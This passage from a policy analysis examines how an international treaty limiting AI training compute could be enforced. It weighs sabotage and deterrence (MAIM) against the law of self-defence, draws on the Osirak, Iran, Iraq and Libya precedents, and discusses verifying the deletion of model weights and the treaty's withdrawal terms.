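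Read literally, the article allows force against an illegal training run only if the work is also "aimed at developing or deploying ASI" (artificial superintelligence). A company that used 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train a better customer-service model would exceed the limit without obviously having that aim. The accuser would therefore have to prove the company's purpose, which is harder than counting operations.

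The safeguards have two weaknesses. A large cluster can exceed the limit within hours, so almost any accuser could claim an emergency and skip the sanctions. The executive council reviews each action afterwards, but the United States or China could veto a finding against its own attack.

Most arms agreements leave the threat of force unstated. Scher and colleagues included an explicit article on it because they consider the threat essential to deterring violators, and because such an article can also restrict the misuse of force.

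### Deterrence without an agreement

MAIM does not require a treaty, because Hendrycks and colleagues expect that rivals would sabotage any state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" and that this prospect would discourage states from making one. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains that the resemblance is limited, since a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state threatens to disable a project before it is finished. The threats would escalate from covert interference to open attack, giving the target several chances to back down.

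| | Article XII | MAIM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers force | Work towards superintelligence that breaks an agreed rule | A project that a rival sees as a bid for dominance |
| Has the target accepted the rule? | Yes, if it is a member | Not necessarily |
| Main evidence | Declarations, inspections and intelligence | Espionage, until states agree on inspections |
| End of the action | Conditions that the acting state has published | No agreed end |

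A state that enforces an agreement can point to a limit the violator accepted and to evidence that others can check. Without an agreement, a state must rely on its own judgement of what its rival is doing, and the rival may not know what would provoke an attack. The approaches overlap. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to discuss red lines and verify one another's projects, and they think deterrence is a realistic way to get governments to accept such checks.

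### Whether rivals could see the project in time

Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers. MIRI, whose researchers later wrote the draft agreement, warned in its essay *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this might happen too fast for a rival to recognise it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections allow months or years.

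Even slow recursive self-improvement has no obvious starting point, because AI takes over research gradually. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, call this a "salami slicing" problem. A state could advance in steps so small that none of them seemed worth a war.

Rivals might also watch for the wrong signs. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) notes that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because its developers had relied on better algorithms rather than more hardware. American analysts might also make the opposite mistake by seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and concluding that it was racing to superintelligence.

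Small error rates add up if governments monitor each other for years. Suppose the United States and China each assess the other every month, and each time have an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the other is making a bid for dominance. Over three years, they would make 72 assessments, and the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.99^72, or just over half. Not every false alarm would lead to an attack, but each would put pressure on leaders to order one.

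Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague threat can still work. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. This is weak evidence that the threat worked, since potential attackers may have had other reasons for restraint. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect talks and inspections to make the red lines clearer over time.

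MIRI finds this partly circular. A state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but the threat is supposed to secure those inspections. The essay proposes setting the red line earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. A compute limit similarly sets an earlier red line, so an agreement would probably make the threat clearer.

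### Whether sabotage would stop the project

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, frontier AI projects are easy to disrupt because their data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, security at most laboratories is poor, and the chip supply chain is fragile.

In a MIRI essay, David Abecassis expects sabotage to delay AI projects rather than stop them, since developers can return to a saved version of a model and continue. In the best-known case of cyber sabotage, the United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet program against Iran's uranium centrifuges, but it probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Abecassis also describes exercises in which people playing the American and Chinese governments often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but never stopped them. He acknowledges that he has seen only a limited number of these exercises.

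The delay needed depends on the aim. Hendrycks and Khoja hope to hold off superintelligence for some years while states build a verification system, and repeated delays might achieve that. Enforcing a low compute limit is much harder. If an attack destroyed 90 per cent of a million H100-equivalents, the remaining 100,000 could still pass 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. They would need more than nine months to pass a limit of 10^27 FLOP.

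The target could also disperse its chips or protect them better. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this would take money and time that the project needed, and would reveal hostile intentions. They are right about the money and time, but the claim about intentions is doubtful, since a state may protect a data centre simply because a rival has threatened to attack it. Dispersal would also make a compute limit harder to verify.

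### Whether anyone would believe the threat

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

A state planning sabotage has to consider how the target might respond. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja think attitudes would change once officials understood what superintelligence could do, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They add that sabotage can deter even if nobody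 knows who carried it out, because the target loses the project either way.

But losing the project may not be a strong enough threat. Iskander Rehman and his RAND colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Iklé saw the same weakness in responses that only restore the military balance. By the earlier calculation, even if sabotage had an 80 per cent chance of succeeding, rivals would have to add a punishment greater than a quarter of the gain. When the expected gain is lasting world dominance, a quarter of it is still enormous, and MIRI concludes that rivals would probably have to threaten things other than AI, with a much higher risk of escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat could be useful even against a state determined to race, because that state might choose less dangerous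 methods or spend more on protection.

*Superintelligence Strategy* aims for stability, but some critics expect MAIM to produce the opposite. Each government might decide to attack first because it feared that the other was about to. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to explain why nuclear powers face less of this pressure. A nuclear first strike pays only if the value of winning exceeds

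(*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) ÷ π

where *I* is the cost of the strike, *D* the damage from retaliation, and π the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate. If *I* = 1 and *D* = 100, the value of winning must exceed about 12 when π is 0.9, but 910 when π is 0.1. Weapons that can survive a first strike therefore make waiting safe. In the paper's model of an AI race, the loser has no such protection, because the winner dominates it in every field.

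That assumption is open to question. Wildeford and Delaney think states could probably protect their nuclear forces even from an opponent with superintelligence. If so, the loser could still retaliate and would have less reason to attack the project.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment gives one country control over the rest. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make their infrastructure and societies more resilient. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of restricting a rival's progress. These strategies are less likely to start a war, but they don't enforce a compute limit. The ability to withstand a rival's attack would also be of limited use if progress were sudden or if the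 main danger were losing control of the AI.

### What the law of self-defence allows

The UN Charter prohibits states from using force against one another unless the Security Council authorises it or they are acting in self-defence, a right Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues base the protective actions they propose on Article 51, and argue that superintelligence could arrive too quickly for states to wait to be attacked.

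Lawyers disagree about how early a state may act in self-defence. On the strictest reading, the attack must have begun. Many accept self-defence against an imminent attack, and they often cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote in 1841 that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

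Some governments, including those of the United States and Britain, now interpret imminence more broadly. They also consider how likely and destructive an attack would be and whether they will have a later chance to prevent it, but there must still be an attack to prevent. A UN panel on security threats concluded in 2004 that a state facing a more distant danger should take its case to the Security Council.

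Many lawyers would therefore consider a strike on a data centre unlawful if the only evidence was a compute breach. A training run is not an armed attack, and its total FLOP does not show that anyone plans one. The developer may want to sell the model, or the model may be too weak to threaten anybody. The strike must also be necessary, which is hard to argue while the other state might still cut the power or admit inspectors. A treaty breach allows other states to use the peaceful responses described earlier, but does not by itself give them a right to use force.

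Hendrycks and Khoja argue that other states could treat a bid for total dominance as an act of war and sabotage as self-defence. Their case would be stronger if intelligence showed that a government was about to finish a model and use it to disable a rival's nuclear forces. The rival could then say that it would have no later chance to defend itself. But exceeding a FLOP limit would not prove that the government had such a plan or that the model could carry it out.

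Article XII could not remove all these objections. A state can allow foreign forces to act on its territory, but lawyers dispute whether consent given in a treaty years earlier still counts if the government objects when the force is used. The UN Charter also overrides conflicting treaties. An agreement among members not to call an attack aggression could not make it lawful to bomb a country that had never joined the treaty.

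These rules also apply to cyber sabotage. Many lawyers treat a cyber operation that physically destroys equipment as a use of force, just as they would a bombing. An operation that only interrupts a training run may not be a use of force, but it can still violate the other state's sovereignty.

Whether a state may lawfully use force against autonomous weapons depends on whether anyone has used them. A state attacked by a swarm of drones may defend itself, whether or not a treaty prohibits those drones, and the attacker's drone depots are lawful military targets. But if a state has only built or stored prohibited drones, its breach of the treaty does not entitle others to bomb the factory. A commercial data centre has more protection than a drone depot. Even during a war, it is normally a civilian object unless it contributes effectively to military action, and an attacker must also weigh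 the harm to hospitals and others that depend on it.

### Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel said that Iraq would have used the reactor to make plutonium for bombs and that attacking it once it was running could have released radioactive material. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter.

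The attack achieved its immediate aim, since Iraq never replaced the reactor. Supporters argue that it kept Saddam Hussein from having nuclear weapons when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Critics reply that Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium, and that French technicians and international inspectors would have made it hard for Iraq to produce any unnoticed.

The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011, from Iraqi sources that became available after the 2003 war, that Iraq had explored a weapons option but had no organised weapons programme before Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. On her account, the attack led Saddam to start a secret programme. Iraq had to enrich uranium, which was slower and more difficult than using plutonium, but by 1991 it was close to being able to build a bomb. Inspectors learned how large the programme was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War.

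Both sides of the dispute may be partly right. The strike removed one route to a bomb and probably strengthened Iraq's determination to find another, though nobody can show what Saddam would have done with an intact reactor. The new programme was also much harder to detect than the old one, and so would make any agreement harder to verify.

### The strikes on Iran

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board found that Iran was not complying with its inspection agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites the next day, and the United States attacked the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. Both governments claimed self-defence, but many international lawyers disputed the claim. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. Iranian authorities counted more than 1,000 dead in the twelve-day war, and about 30 people died in Israel.

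Estimates of the damage differed widely. President Trump said the United States had "obliterated" the enrichment sites. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay at only a few months. The director of the CIA said several key facilities would take years to rebuild, and the Pentagon later estimated a delay of up to two years.

In October 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged sites since June 2025, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). The known plants have therefore been out of use for longer than the leaked assessment suggested. It is unclear how much of this is due to the first strikes, because Iran may have chosen not to rebuild, and attacks hit its nuclear sites again after the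 United States and Israel started another war on 28 February 2026.

The agency also can't rule out work in places it has not seen. Iran declared a new enrichment site at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to see it the next day, but Israel's attack prevented the visit. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the site was or whether it held nuclear material.

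Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the June 2025 war and has since allowed it to return only in part. Massoud (2025), in *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran*, reported in October that inspectors were back in the country but could not enter the three bombed sites. Soon afterwards they visited the Tehran Research Reactor and other facilities (Daily Sabah, *IAEA inspectors return to Iranian nuclear sites*, 2025). In June 2026 Grossi said Tehran was still choosing which places inspectors could see, despite a fairly long ceasefire (Iran International, *US blocks Iraqi oil tankers over alleged Iran tolls*).

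The Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, the first such referral in 20 years. In November the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. This is not evidence that Iran diverted any, but the agency no longer knows the size or location of Iran's stockpile of highly enriched uranium. On 15 November, Iran's deputy foreign minister said inspectors would stay out of the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions were met.

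The June 2025 strikes disabled Iranian plants that inspectors already knew about and left inspectors knowing much less about Iran's uranium. Iran had been restricting inspections since 2021, so access might have shrunk further without a war, but the losses after the strikes were abrupt and much greater than the earlier ones.

The attacks also made inspectors look as if they were gathering intelligence for the attackers. Massoud reports that Iran accused the IAEA of helping Israel and the United States, a charge that Grossi "vigorously" rejected. In November 2026, according to La Nouvelle Tribune, Iran's deputy foreign minister suggested that the agency probably wanted access in order to judge how well American weapons had worked.

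An AI agreement that permitted force would raise the same suspicion. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would receive the location of every large cluster, and Article XII would allow them to attack some of those clusters. A government that feared an attack would have a reason not to register its best chips.

### Why AI projects differ from nuclear sites

Iraq's Osirak reactor took years to build and Iran's enrichment plants took longer, so attackers had time to gather intelligence and choose a date. A large AI cluster could exceed a low compute limit in an afternoon. Attacking before the training run would mean relying on a prediction that it would break the limit. If the attackers waited until afterwards, they might destroy the chips but leave a copy of the finished model somewhere else.

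The targets also differ. Osirak and the Iranian enrichment plants served nuclear programmes, whereas a data centre used to train a forbidden model may also run a bank's payments in the next hall.

Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which Hendrycks and Khoja compare with MAIM, are therefore poor evidence of what would happen if the United States attacked a data centre in China, or China one in the United States. Protective actions would be more believable against a weaker country, and the draft's two leading members could use them to police other countries but not each other.

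## Verifying a return to compliance, or ending the agreement

Sanctions and embargoes are supposed to end once the violator complies again, so the other parties have to decide what would convince them that it has. Stopping the violation is not enough, because a forbidden training run leaves behind a model, and the people who trained it still know how they did it.

### What a remedy has to cover

| What the breach left | What the violator can give up | What others can only watch for | Evidence that should satisfy them |
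| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Excess chips | The chips | Chips that disappeared before inspectors arrived | Serial numbers that match sales records, and witnessed destruction |
| A forbidden training run | The run itself | A restart from a saved snapshot | Power readings, sealed logs and reruns of later work |
| Model weights | Every copy inspectors know of | Hidden copies | Nothing conclusive |
| Knowledge gained | Documents and code, if no copies remain | What the staff do next | Interviews and employment records over several years |
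| An undeclared site | Its equipment and power supply | Construction elsewhere | A visit, then satellite images and electricity records |
| Prohibited weapon software | The installed copies | Stored copies and later updates | Trusted hashes, repeat inspections and sealed attack records |

Koopmanschap and Barten propose that the parties either monitor or dismantle any hidden site they find. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the executive council can require extra monitoring or make the violator surrender hardware. If the violator destroyed chips instead, nobody could salvage the parts without permission. The model that a forbidden run produced is the hardest thing to remove, but the draft's list of remedies does not mention it.

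### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, compare a digital file with a locked safe. Someone who returns the safe unopened has given up its contents, but someone who hands back a file may have kept a copy. *Proving Erasure* (2019) adds that copying ordinary data is undetectable. Inspectors who watch a violator wipe a drive can therefore confirm that this drive is empty, but not that no copies exist elsewhere.

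In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. Developers routinely make many copies during training because they spread the model over many chips and save snapshots. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Tamper-proof logs would not rule out a hidden copy, since the developer has physical access to the chips and might extract the weights by measuring signals that the hardware gives off.

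Cryptographers have found two partial exceptions. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) describes proofs of secure erasure, which work only if the verifier knows how much memory a device has. In the simplest version, the verifier fills the entire memory with random data and asks for it back. A device that returns all of it has no room left for the old contents. Inspectors could clear the servers at a seized site this way, but they couldn't tell whether someone had kept a copy on another drive.

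The other exception is Broadbent and Islam's own method, which encrypts a message in quantum states. Because nobody can copy these states, a recipient who doesn't yet have the key can prove that they have destroyed the message. This doesn't help with a model that a developer has already trained and stored as ordinary data.

According to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), regulators sometimes seek the destruction of a company's model, a remedy known as algorithmic disgorgement. A company officer who falsely swears that the model is gone risks prosecution, but an official who hides a copy on government orders does not, at least in their own country.

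The violator could instead retrain the model to forget its dangerous abilities. Scher and Thiergart think current techniques for doing this are insufficient and that better ones might take one to five years to develop. Even a perfect technique would not change copies made before the retraining.

### Substitutes for proof of deletion

Since the other parties can't rule out a hidden copy of the model, they have to make any such copy hard to use. Surrendering chips prevents the violator from training a successor quickly, but does much less to stop it from running the model it already has. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a few. A cluster of 16 H100s, which the draft leaves unmonitored, has enough memory to hold a one-terabyte model. After a forbidden training run, the parties would therefore have to monitor small clusters too, which Barnett thinks may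 be too difficult.

Inspectors could still check that the violator's large clusters run only approved models. This would prevent the violator from using a hidden copy on a scale that could transform its economy or automate much of its research, but a few analysts could still consult the copy unnoticed.

Interviews can show whether the project's staff have restarted the work elsewhere. The draft lets the United States and China question researchers, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The researcher's own government may oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but its presence is unlikely to encourage frank answers. Scher and colleagues also cite a centre founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. Giving the staff of a closed AI project similar jobs would make it easier to notice if one of them disappeared.

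A fixed period of tighter inspection gives the violator an end to look forward to, but the right length depends on how long the hidden model stays valuable. In an open race, newer models might overtake it within a year or two. If an agreement froze progress, the hidden model could remain the world's most capable for as long as the freeze lasted. The parties could relax visits to former sites after, say, five years, but they should keep checking which models the large clusters run.

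### Returning weapons to compliance

*Verification for International AI Governance* rates the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of serious effort. It predicts that rules on data-centre computing will become verifiable over the same period.

Withdrawal from service is the easiest remedy to check. Inspectors count the drones into a depot, seal it and return to examine the seals. If technicians also remove the processors that recognise targets, the state will need longer to bring the drones back into use. A state at war will probably refuse both measures, so the other parties may have to settle for approved software on drones that stay in service.

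Inspectors would then compare the installed software with the approved version during random visits. If a state left the old program on 5 per cent of a large fleet, a random sample of 60 drones would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one with that program (1 − 0.95^60). If it left the program on 1 per cent, the chance would be only 45 per cent. The state could also change the software the day after a clean inspection, so the parties should require sealed records of attacks for several years, and restore restrictions if an attack has no record and no credible explanation.

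### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in Kuwait, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 687, which required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and all missiles with ranges above 150 kilometres. Iraq had 15 days to declare what it had. The IAEA inspected the nuclear programme, and a new UN commission, UNSCOM, inspected everything else. The Council promised to end the ban on Iraqi oil exports once it agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament.

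Inspectors supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agents. But Iraq had also secretly destroyed undeclared weapons in the summer of 1991, and when it admitted this the next year, it could not document how much it had destroyed. Until 1995 it denied having had an offensive biological weapons programme, and it disclosed much more after Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, defected that August. Each late admission made Iraq's remaining denials harder to believe.

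Iraq had reason to doubt that full compliance would end the sanctions. In March 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations, and the United States could veto any decision to lift them. UNSCOM's inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. Press reports soon afterwards that the United States had used the inspections to spy on Saddam Hussein's government made it harder for the inspectors to return.

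Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 under Hans Blix, who had led the IAEA during the North Korean dispute. In January 2003 he told the Council that Iraq claimed to have made 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed it in 1991, but had provided no convincing evidence of the destruction. In March, before the inspectors had finished, the United States and its allies invaded. Their search team, the Iraq Survey Group, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and found no credible sign that it had resumed production.

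A government that deleted a forbidden model without witnesses would repeat Iraq's mistake of destroying weapons without inspectors present, and would find it harder to prove the destruction later. Inspectors in Iraq could at least dig up and count fragments of the destroyed bombs.

### Libya, 2003 and 2004

Libya approached Britain in March 2003, after talks on compensation for the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie. American and British experts then spent nine months discussing Libya's weapons programmes with the Libyans, according to a statement by Tony Blair reproduced by the Acronym Institute. In October the United States and its partners intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. On 19 December Libya publicly renounced its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and agreed to keep only missiles with ranges of up to 300 kilometres. The Arms Control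 Association reports that it also accepted short-notice IAEA inspections of undeclared sites.

Removal began within weeks. In January 2004 an American aircraft flew out about 25 tonnes of nuclear and missile equipment and documents, and in March a ship took more than 1,000 tonnes.

Sanctions relief for Libya also came in steps. Under the Lockerbie settlement, Libya offered to pay each victim's family $4 million when UN sanctions ended, another $4 million when American sanctions ended and $2 million when Washington removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism (Congressional Research Service, 2004). The UN sanctions ended in September 2003, before Libya renounced its weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lifts More Sanctions on Libya* reports that the White House eased American sanctions in April 2004 as a reward for Libya's progress in dismantling its weapons programmes.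 President Bush lifted most of the rest on 20 September. Two days later, an American official told Congress that verification was "essentially complete" (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Lifts Remaining Economic Sanctions Against Libya*).

The official was partly wrong, because after rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, the new government declared chemical munitions he had hidden. Libya's incomplete disclosure had still won confidence, which Iraq had failed to win even after destroying almost everything.

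Much of the difference between Libya and Iraq lay in how they disarmed. Libya invited foreign experts in and let them take the equipment away, whereas Iraq destroyed weapons without outside witnesses and repeatedly changed its account. Libya also received rewards as it acted, while Iraq was offered a single large reward at the end, which one veto could block.

Another difference, besides cooperation, was that Libya's nuclear programme was at an early stage, so there was less to remove. Libya's motives for disarming are also disputed. The White House gave some of the credit to the invasion of Iraq, while Libya said it had acted of its own free will. The Congressional Research Service's *Disarming Libya* emphasises how long sanctions had damaged its oil exports and economy. North Korea later took Libya as a warning against disarming, because NATO air strikes had helped to overthrow a leader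 who had given up his weapons programmes.

### A staged settlement for a hidden data centre

Suppose inspectors confirm that a state has an undeclared site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws 10 megawatts. The state says the site trained one model for 60 days. At the 16-bit speed used earlier, that is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 20 times the draft's limit. Other states have stopped chip deliveries and frozen some of the government's money. A settlement could look like this:

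| Deadline | Step | Proof required | Relief | Trigger for reversal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 days | Power off the chips and admit inspectors | Meters on the chips' power supply show zero; inspectors have sealed the logs | No new sanctions | Power returns or guards refuse access |
| 30 days | Declare all chips, runs, staff and known copies of the model | Sales, electricity and staff records agree | A quarter of the frozen money | A deliberate omission |
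| 90 days | Move the chips to a monitored site abroad, or destroy them | Serial numbers and destruction certificates | Another quarter | Missing chips that the state can't explain |
| 1 year | Hand over known copies, allow interviews and open small clusters to checks | Inspectors find no sign of the model in use | The remaining money, and chip deliveries to monitored sites | Someone uses the model or blocks an interview |
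| 5 years | Accept ten extra inspections a year that it cannot veto | No further serious breach | Ordinary inspections | A new hidden site or training run |

Inspectors could check the declaration against electricity bills. Running at 10 megawatts for 60 days uses 14,400 megawatt-hours. If the supplier had billed for 24,000, the site could have run for another 40 days, long enough for about 1.4 × 10^25 undeclared FLOP. Small gaps in the chip count matter too. If sales records showed 10,000 chips and inspectors found 9,700, the missing 300 could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 97 days.

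None of the relief depends on proof that every copy of the model is gone. Like Iraq, the state could never meet such a condition, so it would have little reason to take the other steps. The drawback is that the state may recover its money and chip deliveries while keeping a hidden copy. If the other parties consider the model too dangerous for that, they should keep the checks on small clusters permanently and say so at the start.

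The parties can negotiate the size of each payment, but they should not negotiate the triggers. An independent technical finding should automatically restore the restrictions, as under snapback.

### When the violator does not return

If the violator refuses to cooperate, the remaining parties must decide whether to stay bound. When one small country leaves a large agreement with 10,000 chips, the others lose little by keeping the limit among themselves and refusing to sell that country more chips. They could also suspend its benefits and let it rejoin later. If the United States or China began training far above the limit, the other would probably not observe it for long.

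Even then, both would have reason to keep inspectors in each other's data centres, because without them each would have to guess how far ahead its rival was. Negotiators could make continued inspections more likely by putting them in a separate agreement that outlasts the limit.

Withdrawal clauses normally require a notice period, during which the withdrawing state's obligations continue. The period is 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention and 12 months in the draft AI agreement. This gives time for talks, but it can't physically stop a training run. The notice period is useful mainly if inspectors stay and the chips are removed before it ends.

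States can also exploit the wording of a withdrawal clause. When North Korea revived its suspended withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, it claimed it needed to wait only the one day of notice left over from 1993. An AI agreement should restart the full notice period when a state revives a suspended withdrawal, and should state that a departing member remains answerable for earlier breaches.

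For weapons, the Mine Ban Treaty has a stricter rule: a state at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the war ends. The same rule in an autonomous weapons treaty would prevent a government from withdrawing just when it wanted to use the weapons, but would not reliably keep it in compliance. In 2025 Ukraine, which could not withdraw from the Mine Ban Treaty because it was at war, announced that it was suspending the treaty instead.

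### The draft's withdrawal terms

Under the draft AI agreement, a state may leave if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During the 12-month notice period, it must help the other states certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI. It must send its advanced chipmaking equipment and every cluster above the 16-chip threshold to a place the executive council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. After leaving, it could still face sabotage or military force if it worked towards superintelligence.

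Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go further than any they readily found in earlier treaties. The terms would keep a state from joining only to stock up on chips, but they also cover chips the state owned before it joined. A government that expects to forfeit its whole AI industry if it leaves may decide not to join.

A narrower rule would apply only to chips and equipment acquired under the agreement, which would stay under monitoring or go back to the supplier. There is a precedent in nuclear trade, where the Security Council in 2009 encouraged exporters to reserve the right to reclaim material and equipment from a buyer that left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This rule would be easier to accept, but it would have little effect on the United States and China, which already own most of the chips.

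The draft's withdrawal article also does not remove a departing council member's veto, so during its notice period the United States or China could block approval of any place to send its own chips. It could still destroy the chips, but a government leaving to train larger models would not do that.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of the draft. These include switches that let each government permanently disable the other's clusters, chip licences that several countries must keep renewing, and placing key data centres in third countries. Any of these would make the withdrawal terms easier to enforce, but a rival could also use them to shut down computing for hospitals and banks during an unrelated dispute.
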